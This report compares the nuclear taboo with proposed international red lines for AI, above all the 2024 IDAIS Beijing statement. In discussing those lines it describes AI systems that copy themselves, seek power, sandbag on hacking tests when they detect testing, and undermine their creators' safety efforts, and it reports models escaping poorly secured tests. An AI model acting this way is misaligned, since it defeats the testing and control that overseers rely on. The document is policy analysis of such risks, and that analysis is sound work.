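# Proposed international red lines for AI and the nuclear taboo

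## The nuclear taboo and what makes a prohibition categorical

Proposed international red lines for artificial intelligence are limits that scientists and campaigners want governments to observe regardless of the benefit of crossing them. The two main documents are the statement that Chinese and Western scientists issued in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. This section describes which features of the nuclear taboo, the unwritten ban on using nuclear weapons first, these proposed lines share and which they lack. Neither document calls its lines a taboo, so the comparison is an interpretation and may fit badly.

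### Norm, taboo, red line, threshold

A norm is a shared standard of right and wrong conduct for a given kind of actor. For example, the norm against discussing patients socially applies to their doctors but not to the patients themselves.

A taboo is an especially forceful prohibition on something people consider dangerous. People come to follow it without weighing costs and benefits. For example, hardly anyone rules out marrying a sibling by weighing the advantages, and doing so openly would alarm the family whatever the conclusion.

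A red line is a limit that its proponents say nobody may cross, whatever the circumstances or the benefit. For example, a parent might tell a teenager never to get into a car with a driver who has been drinking, even if the driver has had only one beer or the last bus has gone. A threshold, by contrast, is a level of capability or risk that requires a stated response, and people may go past it once that response is in place. For example, a hall may admit more than a certain number of guests only if it has a second fire exit.

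The parent's rule is also a categorical prohibition, which forbids every instance of an act, in any amount and for any purpose. A legal limit on drivers' blood alcohol is not categorical, because it allows some drinking and people can argue about how much.

Anyone can quickly declare a red line, but a taboo exists only when a great many people hold it. Signing an agreement therefore cannot create a taboo, though a declared line may later become one. Writers on nuclear strategy often use "the nuclear threshold" to mean the boundary between using nuclear weapons and not using them. Under the definitions above, that boundary is a line rather than a threshold, because no safeguard makes crossing it acceptable.

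### What the taboo covers

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald gives the fullest account of the nuclear case. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons. She distinguishes the taboo, which is a belief about behaviour, from the behaviour itself, which is the long run of years without a nuclear attack. A world with no taboo could go decades without nuclear war through luck or a lack of bombs, so the record of non-use cannot by itself prove that a taboo exists. She looks for evidence of the belief in diplomatic statements, opinion polls, UN resolutions, treaties, officials' private scruples, and changes in military planning that reduce the role of nuclear weapons.

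Some of her best evidence comes from officials who disliked the taboo. US officials were already using the word in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any tradition of non-use. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, told the National Security Council in October 1953 that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo" from these weapons. Dulles did not share the belief behind the taboo but saw it as a real obstacle, which would be harder to explain if the taboo were only rhetoric.

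The nuclear taboo covers every nuclear weapon, including small ones. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) pointed out that by the end of the Eisenhower administration engineers could build a nuclear weapon with less explosive force than the largest conventional bombs. If people sorted weapons by the damage they do, they would treat the smallest nuclear ones like artillery. They do not; as Schelling put it, "size was no excuse from the curse." Tannenwald calls the result a bright-line norm. A government either has used a nuclear weapon or has not, and any use immediately puts it in a new world whose consequences nobody can foresee.

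The nuclear taboo is weaker than the taboos of ordinary life in some respects, as Tannenwald acknowledges. One is that the law does not fully back it. A treaty forbids the use of chemical weapons, but when she wrote there was no equivalent for nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly had repeatedly declared nuclear use illegal, but the United States and other nuclear powers had consistently voted against those resolutions. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the World Court found nuclear use "generally" unlawful but could not reach a definite conclusion about use by a state whose survival was at stake. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, has since outlawed both use and possession for its members, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

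Law has narrowed the scope for using nuclear weapons. Treaties set up regions free of them, and the nuclear powers have promised not to use theirs against non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Each agreement adds a forum in which a government would have to defend a decision to use the weapons, and Tannenwald thinks that together the agreements raise the burden of proof considerably, even without an outright ban.

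The taboo also permits possession, unlike the Hindu taboo on beef, whose observers don't keep beef in reserve. The five nuclear states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises may keep their weapons until they disarm, which they have not done, and may train to fire them. Sceptics ask how something that armies rehearse can be taboo. Tannenwald concedes much of this. She writes that a fully robust taboo would lead states to scrap their arsenals, and that they have gone only part of the way, with use now unthinkable for almost every purpose except "last resort". She argues that prohibitions generally make exceptions harder to justify and rarely make violations impossible.

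That seems right about prohibitions in general, but the nuclear case still falls slightly short of the strict definition, because a government decides it has reached a last resort by weighing its options. The taboo as Tannenwald defines it also covers only first use. A state that answers a nuclear attack in kind does not break it, and mutual deterrence depends on the expectation that the state would answer. The taboo comes close to prohibiting nuclear use in any amount, but it has gaps for certain purposes.

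### From approval to prohibition

Tannenwald reports that about 86 percent of Americans polled shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Most US leaders saw the attacks as a continuation of their strategic bombing. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, and estimates of the immediate deaths at Hiroshima range from 70,000 to 80,000. Pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists protested. Approval later fell to slightly more than half by 1994, according to Tannenwald, and to 45 percent by 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*.

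The nuclear taboo developed after the weapon did. The public of 1945 knew little about radiation, and fuller knowledge might have produced some of the revulsion by itself. But politics affected what people knew. The US War Department worked to play down the evidence of radiation sickness, and Tannenwald suggests that officials feared people would class the bomb with poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War but not in the Second. In 1945 people could have classed the atomic bomb either with gas or with the bombing of cities, which nearly everyone had come to accept.

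Two moral views of nuclear weapons competed. The older one, which came naturally to soldiers, held that technology has no moral character and that right and wrong depend on how people use it. On this view, sinking a submarine far out at sea with a nuclear depth charge is no worse than sinking it with a conventional one. The rival view held that any use of a nuclear weapon is wrong because the weapon itself is morally unacceptable.

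The Eisenhower administration campaigned for the neutral view. A policy document it approved in October 1953 treated nuclear weapons as available for use like other munitions, and in December 1954 NATO formally adopted the first use of tactical nuclear weapons against a conventional Soviet attack. Dulles told the public that atomic weapons were merely more destructive than earlier ones, and in 1957 he wrote that newer designs could substantially confine their effects to chosen targets. This argument is reasonable. Anyone who objects to nuclear weapons because they kill innocent people has to admit that a small bomb on a tank column in an empty desert kills fewer of them than a conventional raid on a city. But the campaign failed. By 1958 Eisenhower was telling Dulles that as much as two-thirds of the world, and half of American opinion, opposed their policy.

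Tannenwald explains the outcome by four pathways, one of which is pressure from society. In 1950 about 500 million people signed the Stockholm petition to ban the bomb, and after the hydrogen-bomb tests of 1954 a movement of scientists, churches, students and housewives spread across North America, Western Europe and Japan. Fear of fallout drove much of the movement. By 1953 researchers had found radioactive strontium in milk products. The movement shifted the argument from explosive power to poison and illness, which led people to see the bomb as more like poison gas. From the mid-1950s American polls showed majorities against first use, well before most leaders considered opposing it.

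Power politics also contributed to the taboo. The Soviet Union had the larger conventional army, so it stood to gain if the world came to despise the nuclear weapons on which the West relied. It regularly proposed a ban while building its own arsenal, and it was involved in the Stockholm petition, which a communist-led body had started. American officials thought the proposals were propaganda, and they were largely right. But both powers felt obliged to attend disarmament talks to keep their moral standing, and by taking part they spread the language that constrained them.

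Individual leaders also shaped the taboo, some out of conscience and some because they had concluded that the weapons were militarily useless. President Truman, who had ordered the bombings, refused to give the armed forces custody of the bomb and in 1946 put it under a civilian commission. Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretaries of defence and state in the 1960s, defended a NATO strategy that threatened first use, but they quietly let it be known that they would never advise using nuclear weapons first. Tannenwald gives chance a large role in this history. She writes that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

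The remaining pathway is repetition. Governments refrained from using nuclear weapons for many reasons, some of them merely practical, such as a shortage of bombs. Non-use became a convention, and after enough years people felt obliged to follow it. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build a norm, because early restraint doesn't need a moral motive. But the process is slow, and in this case it was helped by the difficulty of making nuclear weapons, which kept the number of states that had them small while the convention formed.

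The strongest nuclear power opposed the taboo through most of this history. Tannenwald emphasizes this because scholars of international politics commonly assume that powerful states make security norms to suit themselves. In her account, the pressure for the taboo came largely from activists, states without nuclear weapons and the UN, which set nuclear weapons apart in 1948 when one of its commissions defined "weapons of mass destruction". Rivalry between the great powers and, from the 1960s, their nuclear stalemate reinforced a taboo that had already begun to form.

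### Why "none" is easier to hold than "some"

For Tannenwald, the moral core of the taboo is two old principles: armies should spare non-combatants, and they should not cause destruction out of proportion to their aim. But the taboo forbids more than those principles do. The neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills mostly by radiation and does comparatively little blast damage, met the requirements of just-war theory at least in principle. It provoked such opposition in 1977 and 1978 that President Carter did not go ahead with it. Opponents feared that it would blur the line between nuclear and conventional war. The drawback of a categorical rule is that it forbids some acts to which the reason behind it does not apply, so its advocates have to explain what benefit makes up for this.

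Schelling's answer relies on the idea of a focal point, a solution that parties settle on without full communication because it stands out to all of them. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange town, with no telephones, will probably both walk to the main station. The station works as a meeting place as long as each friend expects the other to think of it, even if another place would be better.

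Enemies in a war have a similar problem. They share an interest in keeping the war limited, but they can hardly negotiate, and each must guess where the other will stop. If they tried to allow some nuclear use, they would need a maximum bomb size, but a slightly larger bomb would look much the same. They would also need a list of permitted targets, and each side would favour the list that suited its own arsenal. Every breach would be arguable and would invite a slightly bigger reply. A ban on all nuclear use avoids these problems. It requires no measurement and doesn't depend on either side's preferred number, and a single explosion shows both sides that it has been broken. In the lecture, Schelling recalls the argument that once the weapons came into combat their size would inevitably escalate, "there being no natural stopping place", and mentions that people sometimes compared this to one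 little drink for a recovering alcoholic.

He noticed that experts applied the rule well outside war. Engineers once proposed digging canals and harbours with nuclear explosives, and he says the decisive objection was that this would accustom the world to nuclear explosions. A scheme in the 1970s proposed making clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns and collecting the steam. Arms controllers and energy analysts dismissed it unanimously and, as far as he could see, without argument. Whatever the scheme's merits, their response is an example of following a prohibition without weighing benefits against harms.

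Schelling finds the same all-or-none quality in poison gas and, less obviously, in nationality. He argues that sending a company of American infantry to someone else's war would count as a greater act of participation than sending five billion dollars' worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts. He also warns that an official who dislikes such a line can undermine it by breaking it when hardly anything is at stake, so that it no longer restrains anyone when the stakes are higher.

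Tannenwald accepts much of this but denies that it is an explanation. She replies that focal points depend on culture, politics and who the parties are, rather than occurring naturally. The station, for example, stands out only to people who know that towns have stations. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons "did not always exist but had to be created," and people then had to defend it each time new technology produced a smaller and more usable warhead.

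Schelling and Tannenwald disagree less than it may seem. Schelling himself says that a large part of the uniqueness of nuclear weapons comes from people perceiving them as unique, and he calls their separate status a convention. On Tannenwald's reading, he leaves out the history of how that convention arose. That history supports her in one respect, because "none" was as simple a rule in 1954 as it is now, yet NATO adopted first use that year, so a rule's simplicity is not enough to make governments want it. But Schelling's logic explains why, once enough people wanted a limit, it settled at zero and stayed there, even though a cap on size or a list of targets would have been a more natural compromise. The focal-point argument explains which limits last better than it explains which ones people will work to establish.

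### Taboo or tradition

Some scholars think "taboo" is too strong a word. The political scientist T. V. Paul used "tradition" instead in the title of his 2009 book, *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*. Scott Sagan, of Stanford University, had argued for the same word in 2004, and Tannenwald gives a fair account of his argument. Sagan held that prudence explains non-use better than morality does, because governments worried about material facts and the precedent they would set. He also proposed distinguishing a taboo from a tradition by whether it survives a violation, since a tradition breaks easily.

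Tannenwald answers that leaders themselves spoke of an obligation and felt constrained by it, which prudence alone would not explain. She is more guarded about Sagan's test. Taboos on incest or child abuse survive many violations because the violations are mostly hidden and a large community remains to condemn them. A nuclear attack would be very public, and it would occur in a small society of states with few means of containing the damage. She thinks the taboo could survive one use by terrorists, and perhaps even one by a great power, but only if other governments made extraordinary efforts to restore it. This has never been tested, and her own description suggests something between the two words.

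The more troubling evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers give groups of people slightly different versions of a story and compare their answers. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) used one to test whether Americans treat nuclear use as unthinkable, and found only a weak aversion. Support for a nuclear strike rose dramatically when nuclear weapons were more effective than conventional ones at destroying an important target. Those who opposed a strike seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other states might one day follow against the United States or its allies.

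Sagan and Valentino (2017) then tested a harder case in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, using an imaginary war with Iran that, according to Stanford News (2017), recreated the choice the United States faced in 1945. In 2015, they asked a representative sample of Americans to choose between two ways of fighting on. One was to continue a ground invasion, at an estimated cost of 20,000 American soldiers' lives. The other was to drop a nuclear weapon on a city in Iran, where about 100,000 civilians were expected to die. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* reports that 56 percent preferred the nuclear strike. The Harvard Crimson (2017) quotes Sagan as saying that 60 percent "supported" the decision to use the bomb, but this is a different measure because a person can support a decision without having preferred it. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* also reports that a majority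 still put American troops and war aims first when the strike would kill millions of foreign civilians.

A different group read the same story, except that the air strike used conventional weapons. It still killed 100,000 people, and 67 percent preferred it to the invasion, 11 points more than preferred the nuclear strike. Because the death toll was the same, the gap roughly measures aversion to nuclear weapons as such, which affected the preference of only about one respondent in nine. These results seem inconsistent with the older polls. By 2015 fewer than half of Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima, yet that same year most of a national sample preferred to do something similar to an Iranian city. People probably condemn an act more readily in general, or in the past, than in a story where it would save their own soldiers' lives.

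Such stories may not measure anything that would matter in a war. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the earlier experiments relied on fictitious scenarios without real political stakes, and they built their own around Donald Trump's actual statements on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. Follow-up studies include Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), and Smetana and Onderco (2023). *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, calls the accumulated evidence that norms play a limited role in public attitudes impressive, if contested, but argues that the theory behind this literature is flawed. One weakness of the early designs was that respondents did not hear both sides. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), describes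 a 2025 experiment by Sagan, Valentino and colleagues that tested hawkish and dovish arguments directly against each other.

The opinions of presidents and foreigners also matter, since a president would decide whether to use nuclear weapons and people abroad would react. Schwartz (2024) quotes an assessment of a possible nuclear war against the Soviet Union which expected Americans to rally behind the war and doubts about its justice to be proportionately more common abroad, particularly in Western Europe. Tannenwald places the taboo at the level of the international community and does not claim that every country has absorbed it equally, so a permissive American public does not refute her. It does weaken her account, because she counts public opinion both as evidence for the taboo and as one of the forces that held leaders back. Public opposition that gives way as soon as 20,000 soldiers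 are at risk is a weaker restraint than her account needs.

The surveys show that many Americans weigh the costs and benefits of nuclear use, which counts against a taboo in the strict sense. The findings do less to undermine the prohibition itself. People in the 2013 experiment who opposed nuclear use for fear of setting a precedent were also weighing consequences, but they concluded that a single use should be treated as the end of the restraint. This is Schelling's argument, which they held out of self-interest. A prohibition can be categorical in its content, "none at all", even when many people support it out of prudence.

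### Six features for the comparison

The list below is this report's own summary, used to judge the AI proposals. It draws on Tannenwald and Schelling, but neither gives such a list, and another reader of the same history might divide it differently.

1. One recognisable act. The taboo forbids setting off a nuclear weapon against an enemy, and nobody needs a technical definition to know what that means.

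2. A ban that covers any amount and any purpose. The nuclear taboo meets this fully for amount. For purpose it meets it less well, because of retaliation and the last resort.

3. An identifiable doer. Tannenwald counted eight nuclear powers in 2005, few enough for each to watch the others. The feature weakens if terrorists obtain a bomb, and she doubts that the taboo would mean much to them.

4. A remembered catastrophe. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, whom Schelling quotes, wrote on the fortieth anniversary of the bombings that Hiroshima was undergoing a kind of "sanctification", with observances like those of a major religious holiday. Given the polls of 1945, the memory must have acquired much of this force afterwards.

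5. Severe consequences that everyone expects from a breach. Some of these are military, above all escalation without a stopping place. Others are moral: Rusk wrote that after a nuclear attack Americans "would have worn the mark of Cain for generations". What other states would in fact do to the offender is much less certain than the dread of it.

6. A long record of restraint. President Johnson spoke in 1964 of 19 "peril-filled years" in which no nation had used the atom against another, and Schelling took him to mean that the years themselves had become an investment, one that a single use would throw away. The count stood at sixty when Schelling gave his lecture and has since passed eighty. He asked whether the tradition could have mended itself if some president had broken it early on, and his answer was that we do not know.

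## The five red lines of the 2024 Beijing statement

On 10 and 11 March 2024, Chinese and Western experts met at the Aman Summer Palace hotel in Beijing and agreed on five things that no AI system should do or be able to do. It was the second International Dialogue on AI Safety. Four computer scientists had convened the first in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, lists the hosts as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the non-profit FAR.AI.

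AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, counts 24 signatories. They include Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who studies AI governance, also signed. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed too, although neither had previously expressed major concern about such risks. The statement has no binding requirements, according to the newsletter. IDAIS's published list of Beijing signatories includes nobody from the big American developers, though Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the next statement.

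On the second day, the scientists presented their text to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The organisers write that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' own impression and doesn't show what the officials would have accepted.

The group had already proposed red lines at its first meeting, near Oxford, but had not listed any. Its statement from that meeting, which Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI published in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), recommended that crossing a line should lead to the immediate shutdown of the system and all its copies. The Beijing statement listed five red lines but did not include the automatic shutdown.

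### What the lines forbid

Each red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is only a sentence or two long. The signatories call the list "non-exhaustive" and promise to add to it at later meetings.

The line on autonomous replication or improvement forbids any system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance." The ban covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. An AI system that manages a company's servers would cross the line if it could move the file containing its trained model to a machine elsewhere and start it running there without anyone's permission. It would also cross the line if it could train a better successor by itself. On a strict reading of "assistance," permission is not enough, and a system that could do all the work of building its successor once a manager said yes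 would still cross the line. The signatories may have meant only that people should stay involved, but a company that hopes to hand its research over to AI would need to know which reading applies.

The red line on power seeking is that no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence." An assistant that books a firm's travel would cross this line if it gave itself access to the firm's bank accounts. "Unduly" is difficult to apply because an assistant may need wider access to do its job well, and any system that people find useful gains some influence. Someone has to decide how much is too much, and the statement doesn't specify who.

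The red line on weapons, which relies partly on existing law, forbids AI systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" or that violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Applying the first part requires comparing what people can do with the system to what they could do without it. A chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook changes very little, while one that corrects someone's failed attempts to make nerve gas may change a lot. The second part is loosely worded, since only states can join the conventions. It probably means that AI should not help anyone break them. This is the only one of the five red lines that deals directly with nuclear weapons.

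Under the cyberattack red line, no system may be "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm." A chatbot does not cross this line by helping a criminal with one step of an attack, because a person is still running the attack. A system that can deface a website by itself does not cross it either, because the damage is too small. The signatories give no figure for serious losses.

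The deception line forbids any system able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross one of the other lines. This covers a system that performs badly on hacking tests whenever it detects a test, and well afterwards, but not other kinds of deception, such as misleading a customer about the price of a sofa. The wording does not mention intention, so regulators would not have to settle whether the system meant to mislead them.

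The deception line protects the other four because testing and watching a system is the only way to find out whether it respects them. If the system can reliably spoil the tests, regulators learn nothing from a good result on replication or weapons. Zeng Yi, who signed the statement, makes a similar point in a later paper with Guan and colleagues, *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*. The paper proposes four red lines, the first of which is that AI must not bypass or mislead human oversight, and calls that line the foundation for enforcing the rest. The Beijing statement's deception line applies only to AI systems, however, so a company that hides a bad test result from its regulator does not cross it.

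Zeng and colleagues also criticise the Beijing list as "somewhat ad hoc" and lacking a theory to justify it. They divide an AI disaster into a trigger, a failure of the system and the spread of the damage, and look for red lines that would interrupt each stage. One of their lines, which has no counterpart in the Beijing list, forbids AI to help anyone carry out mass surveillance, control or manipulation without consent. Their criticism is fair, and they accept that the statement was only a first step. But their own lines look harder to apply. One forbids AI to independently research technologies "lacking clear benefits for human well-being", and regulators would have to argue about the benefits in every case. Governments may find the Beijing list easier to agree on, even though it is less systematic.

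### Abilities and actions

The replication, cyberattack and deception lines forbid an ability, so a system breaches them as soon as it is able to do what they describe, even if it never does. The power-seeking line forbids an action, so a system that could take over a company's accounts does not breach it unless it does so. The weapons line forbids an effect on people, though in practice regulators could treat it like a line on ability by running a trial to measure how much help the system gives.

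The nuclear taboo forbids using nuclear weapons but tolerates possessing them. The Beijing lines that forbid abilities are stricter, and resemble a ban on building the bomb more than a ban on dropping it. The advantage of forbidding an ability is that a developer can test for it before releasing a system, whereas a forbidden action can be observed only once it has begun.

The drawback is that dangerous abilities overlap with useful ones. A system that can find and repair a flaw in a bank's software can probably exploit it too, and one that can install programs on rented servers can probably install a copy of itself. The signatories also did not settle what "able" means. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and it is unclear whether a model that has the skills to attack a bank but normally refuses counts as able to do it. If such a model does not count, the line is much easier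 to respect, but a user who gets around the refusal puts the system back over it.

Within a week, the organisers blurred these differences by describing a ban on developing systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators". This wording treats power seeking as an ability and drops the words "unduly" and "consistently", which makes the lines sound closer to absolute than the ones the scientists signed.

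### The enforcement roadmap

More than half of the statement concerns enforcement. The signatories want governments first to require developers in their own countries, immediately, to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of capability or compute (the amount of calculation used in training). A developer may cross these thresholds as long as it registers, so they are not red lines. Registration would let governments know which powerful systems exist on their territory and help them stop dangerous ones from spreading or running.

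National rules alone would leave companies free to move to the laxest country, so the roadmap calls for regulators everywhere to adopt matching requirements. To enforce this, a country's access to global markets would depend on its regulations passing an international audit. A careful company in a lax country would presumably lose its foreign customers too, which would give it a reason to press its government for better rules.

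The signatories write that the arrangement would effectively prevent the development of systems that breach the lines. That seems optimistic, because losing export markets would hurt a company that depends on foreign subscribers but would do little to a military laboratory or a firm with enough customers at home. The United States and China both have very large home markets. According to AI Safety in China, Xue Lan compared possible global rules on AI's "bottom lines" with those on civil aviation safety in an interview that month, and thought that national governments might handle the ordinary social risks.

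The roadmap also puts the burden of proof on developers. They would have to "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed", whether by rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A drug company similarly has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. If regulators had to prove that an AI system was dangerous, they would usually fail, because developers know far more about their systems than regulators do. But it is much harder to show that a system lacks an ability than to show that it has one, since a tester who cannot get a model to copy itself may have asked in the wrong way.

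The statement's one firm number is its call for AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, a share the scientists had already proposed in 2023. Some of them individually asked for less. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy, supported a minimum of 10 or 15 percent in remarks later that March, and that Ya-Qin Zhang had taken a similar position. Zhang Hongjiang said that makers of equipment for nuclear power plants spend 95 percent of their research and development budgets on safety. The newsletter said even his lower figure for AI might be controversial.

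### What the statement takes from the Cold War

The signatories argue from nuclear history in one sentence, saying that during the worst years of the Cold War "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" and that humanity now needs to coordinate again. Silicon UK took this as a comparison with bilateral Cold War efforts to prevent nuclear war, which is the natural reading. The signatories credit meetings between scientists and cooperation between governments. Their sentence does not mention the norm of non-use, Hiroshima, or the public revulsion that Tannenwald describes.

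The closest precedent is probably the Pugwash conferences, and Gardels compares IDAIS with them in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet and warn of the nuclear danger. About thirty of them gathered in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, and the meetings continued for decades. Gardels credits the meetings with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. He is likely to favor the group, since he edits the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the third IDAIS meeting.

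Unlike a taboo, treaties of this kind set terms that governments have to negotiate, such as which tests are allowed or who may possess which weapons. The nuclear taboo had no agreed text, and it grew despite opposition from the strongest nuclear power. The Beijing roadmap follows the treaty model. It includes audits and multilateral institutions, and it tries to keep the most dangerous technologies from spreading while sharing the benefits of AI, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear technology. Yet the red lines begin "No AI system should", which sounds more like a taboo than a negotiated limit on missiles. The comparison with the nuclear taboo therefore has to rest on the form of the lines, because the signatories do not cite the taboo's history.

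Gardels argues that only the "ethical weight" of disinterested scientists can counter the money and security fears that drive AI development. But some signatories of the Beijing statement run AI companies, so they are not disinterested. Scientists also did not build the nuclear taboo alone, since a mass movement campaigned alongside them. The Beijing statement had 24 signatures and no comparable movement, although a public campaign cited it the following year.

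### Venice, Shanghai and London

IDAIS met in Venice in September 2024 to work out how to enforce the five lines. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) refers back to the lines and proposes setting "early-warning thresholds" before them. These are levels of capability that indicate a model may cross a red line or come close to it. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

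This set a procedure for meeting the burden of proof, but it slightly softened the red lines. A model that exceeds an early-warning threshold may already have crossed a red line, yet it faces closer scrutiny rather than an outright ban. The signatories admitted that testing gives only a coarse picture of a model and that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist. Many of them had signed a consensus statement on the red lines six months earlier, but they wrote that scientists still had to build further consensus.

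The signatories therefore added monitoring after release, an international body to coordinate national authorities, and research into verification. Devices built into AI chips, for example, might one day let one state check another's declarations about its training runs. The signatories were encouraged by earlier agreements that had relied on trusted verification. Dong, however, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that even the inspection record of arms control offers only limited guidance for AI, and expects continued disagreement over where to draw red lines.

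One Venice proposal was that states could give AI engineers an individual duty to protect the public interest, similar to the duties of doctors and lawyers. This comes closer to creating a norm than anything in the Beijing roadmap, because it would set a standard of conduct for a profession and leave its members to hold one another to it. The demand for research funding may have weakened. Gardels printed a version of the statement in which funds for safety and verification research would eventually reach a third of AI research and development, but an archived copy says "a significant fraction" instead.

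The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, focused on deception and on misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The signatories wrote that some systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier IDAIS statements had treated such risks as largely in the future. The signatories did not say that any system had crossed the deception line, which would require it to mislead its makers consistently.

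The Shanghai statement also shifted the red lines from abilities to actions. It called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Three of the Beijing lines had forbidden abilities, and the change may reflect a judgement that some of those abilities were coming anyway. Limits on actions are easier for developers to accept, since a capable system that behaves well does not break them, but compliance is harder to check because nobody can confirm before release that a system will never do something.

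That month the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the meeting, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing AI risks. It is more technical than the Beijing statement and sets both red lines and early-warning indicators. It keeps some of the Beijing lines, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, and adds persuasion and collusion between systems. Power seeking does not have its own heading. A companion report gives the results of tests on 18 models for signs that they had passed the indicators or the red lines.

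The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, and its statement does not use the words "red line". Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a page from Ya-Qin Zhang's institute, gives the full text. The statement deals with cyberattacks and biological attacks by terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought some damage was now likely. The statement mentions loss of control over AI only in a warning near the end, and does not mention replication, power seeking or deception.

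The London signatories proposed capability thresholds for cyberattacks. A legal compact, rather than voluntary promises, would require testing for any model above a threshold and might delay its release, though not necessarily permanently. Developers would give trusted defenders early access to the most capable models so that they could repair weaknesses before others found them. In biology, only approved users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, would have access to the most dangerous capabilities until better defences exist. Under the Beijing lines, no system should have certain dangerous abilities, whereas the London signatories accept that some systems have them and would restrict who may use them.

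IDAIS does not appear to have abandoned its red lines. Each meeting had its own subject, and the London signatories did not withdraw anything agreed in Beijing or Shanghai. But they wrote that frontier systems could already carry out offensive operations that once took specialists weeks, and a ban on having an ability is of little use once several companies have it.

The London signatories also changed the nuclear comparison. They cite Chernobyl, which they say decimated the nuclear industry and still holds back civilian nuclear power even though modern designs are much safer. They fear that an AI catastrophe would destroy public trust in the same way and waste the technology's benefits. The scientists treat lasting public dread as one of the harms to avoid, although it helped create the nuclear taboo.

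Some of the same scientists have since made a similar demand outside IDAIS. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that Hinton and Bengio signed an open letter in October 2026, after several AI models had escaped poorly secured tests and compromised outside systems. The signatories ask developers to initially isolate models capable of cyberattacks from external networks. They also call for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI.

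## The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines

The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, at a UN meeting marking the organisation's eightieth anniversary. The campaign asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross. Three organisations launched it: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI; and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which had published the first IDAIS statement two years earlier.

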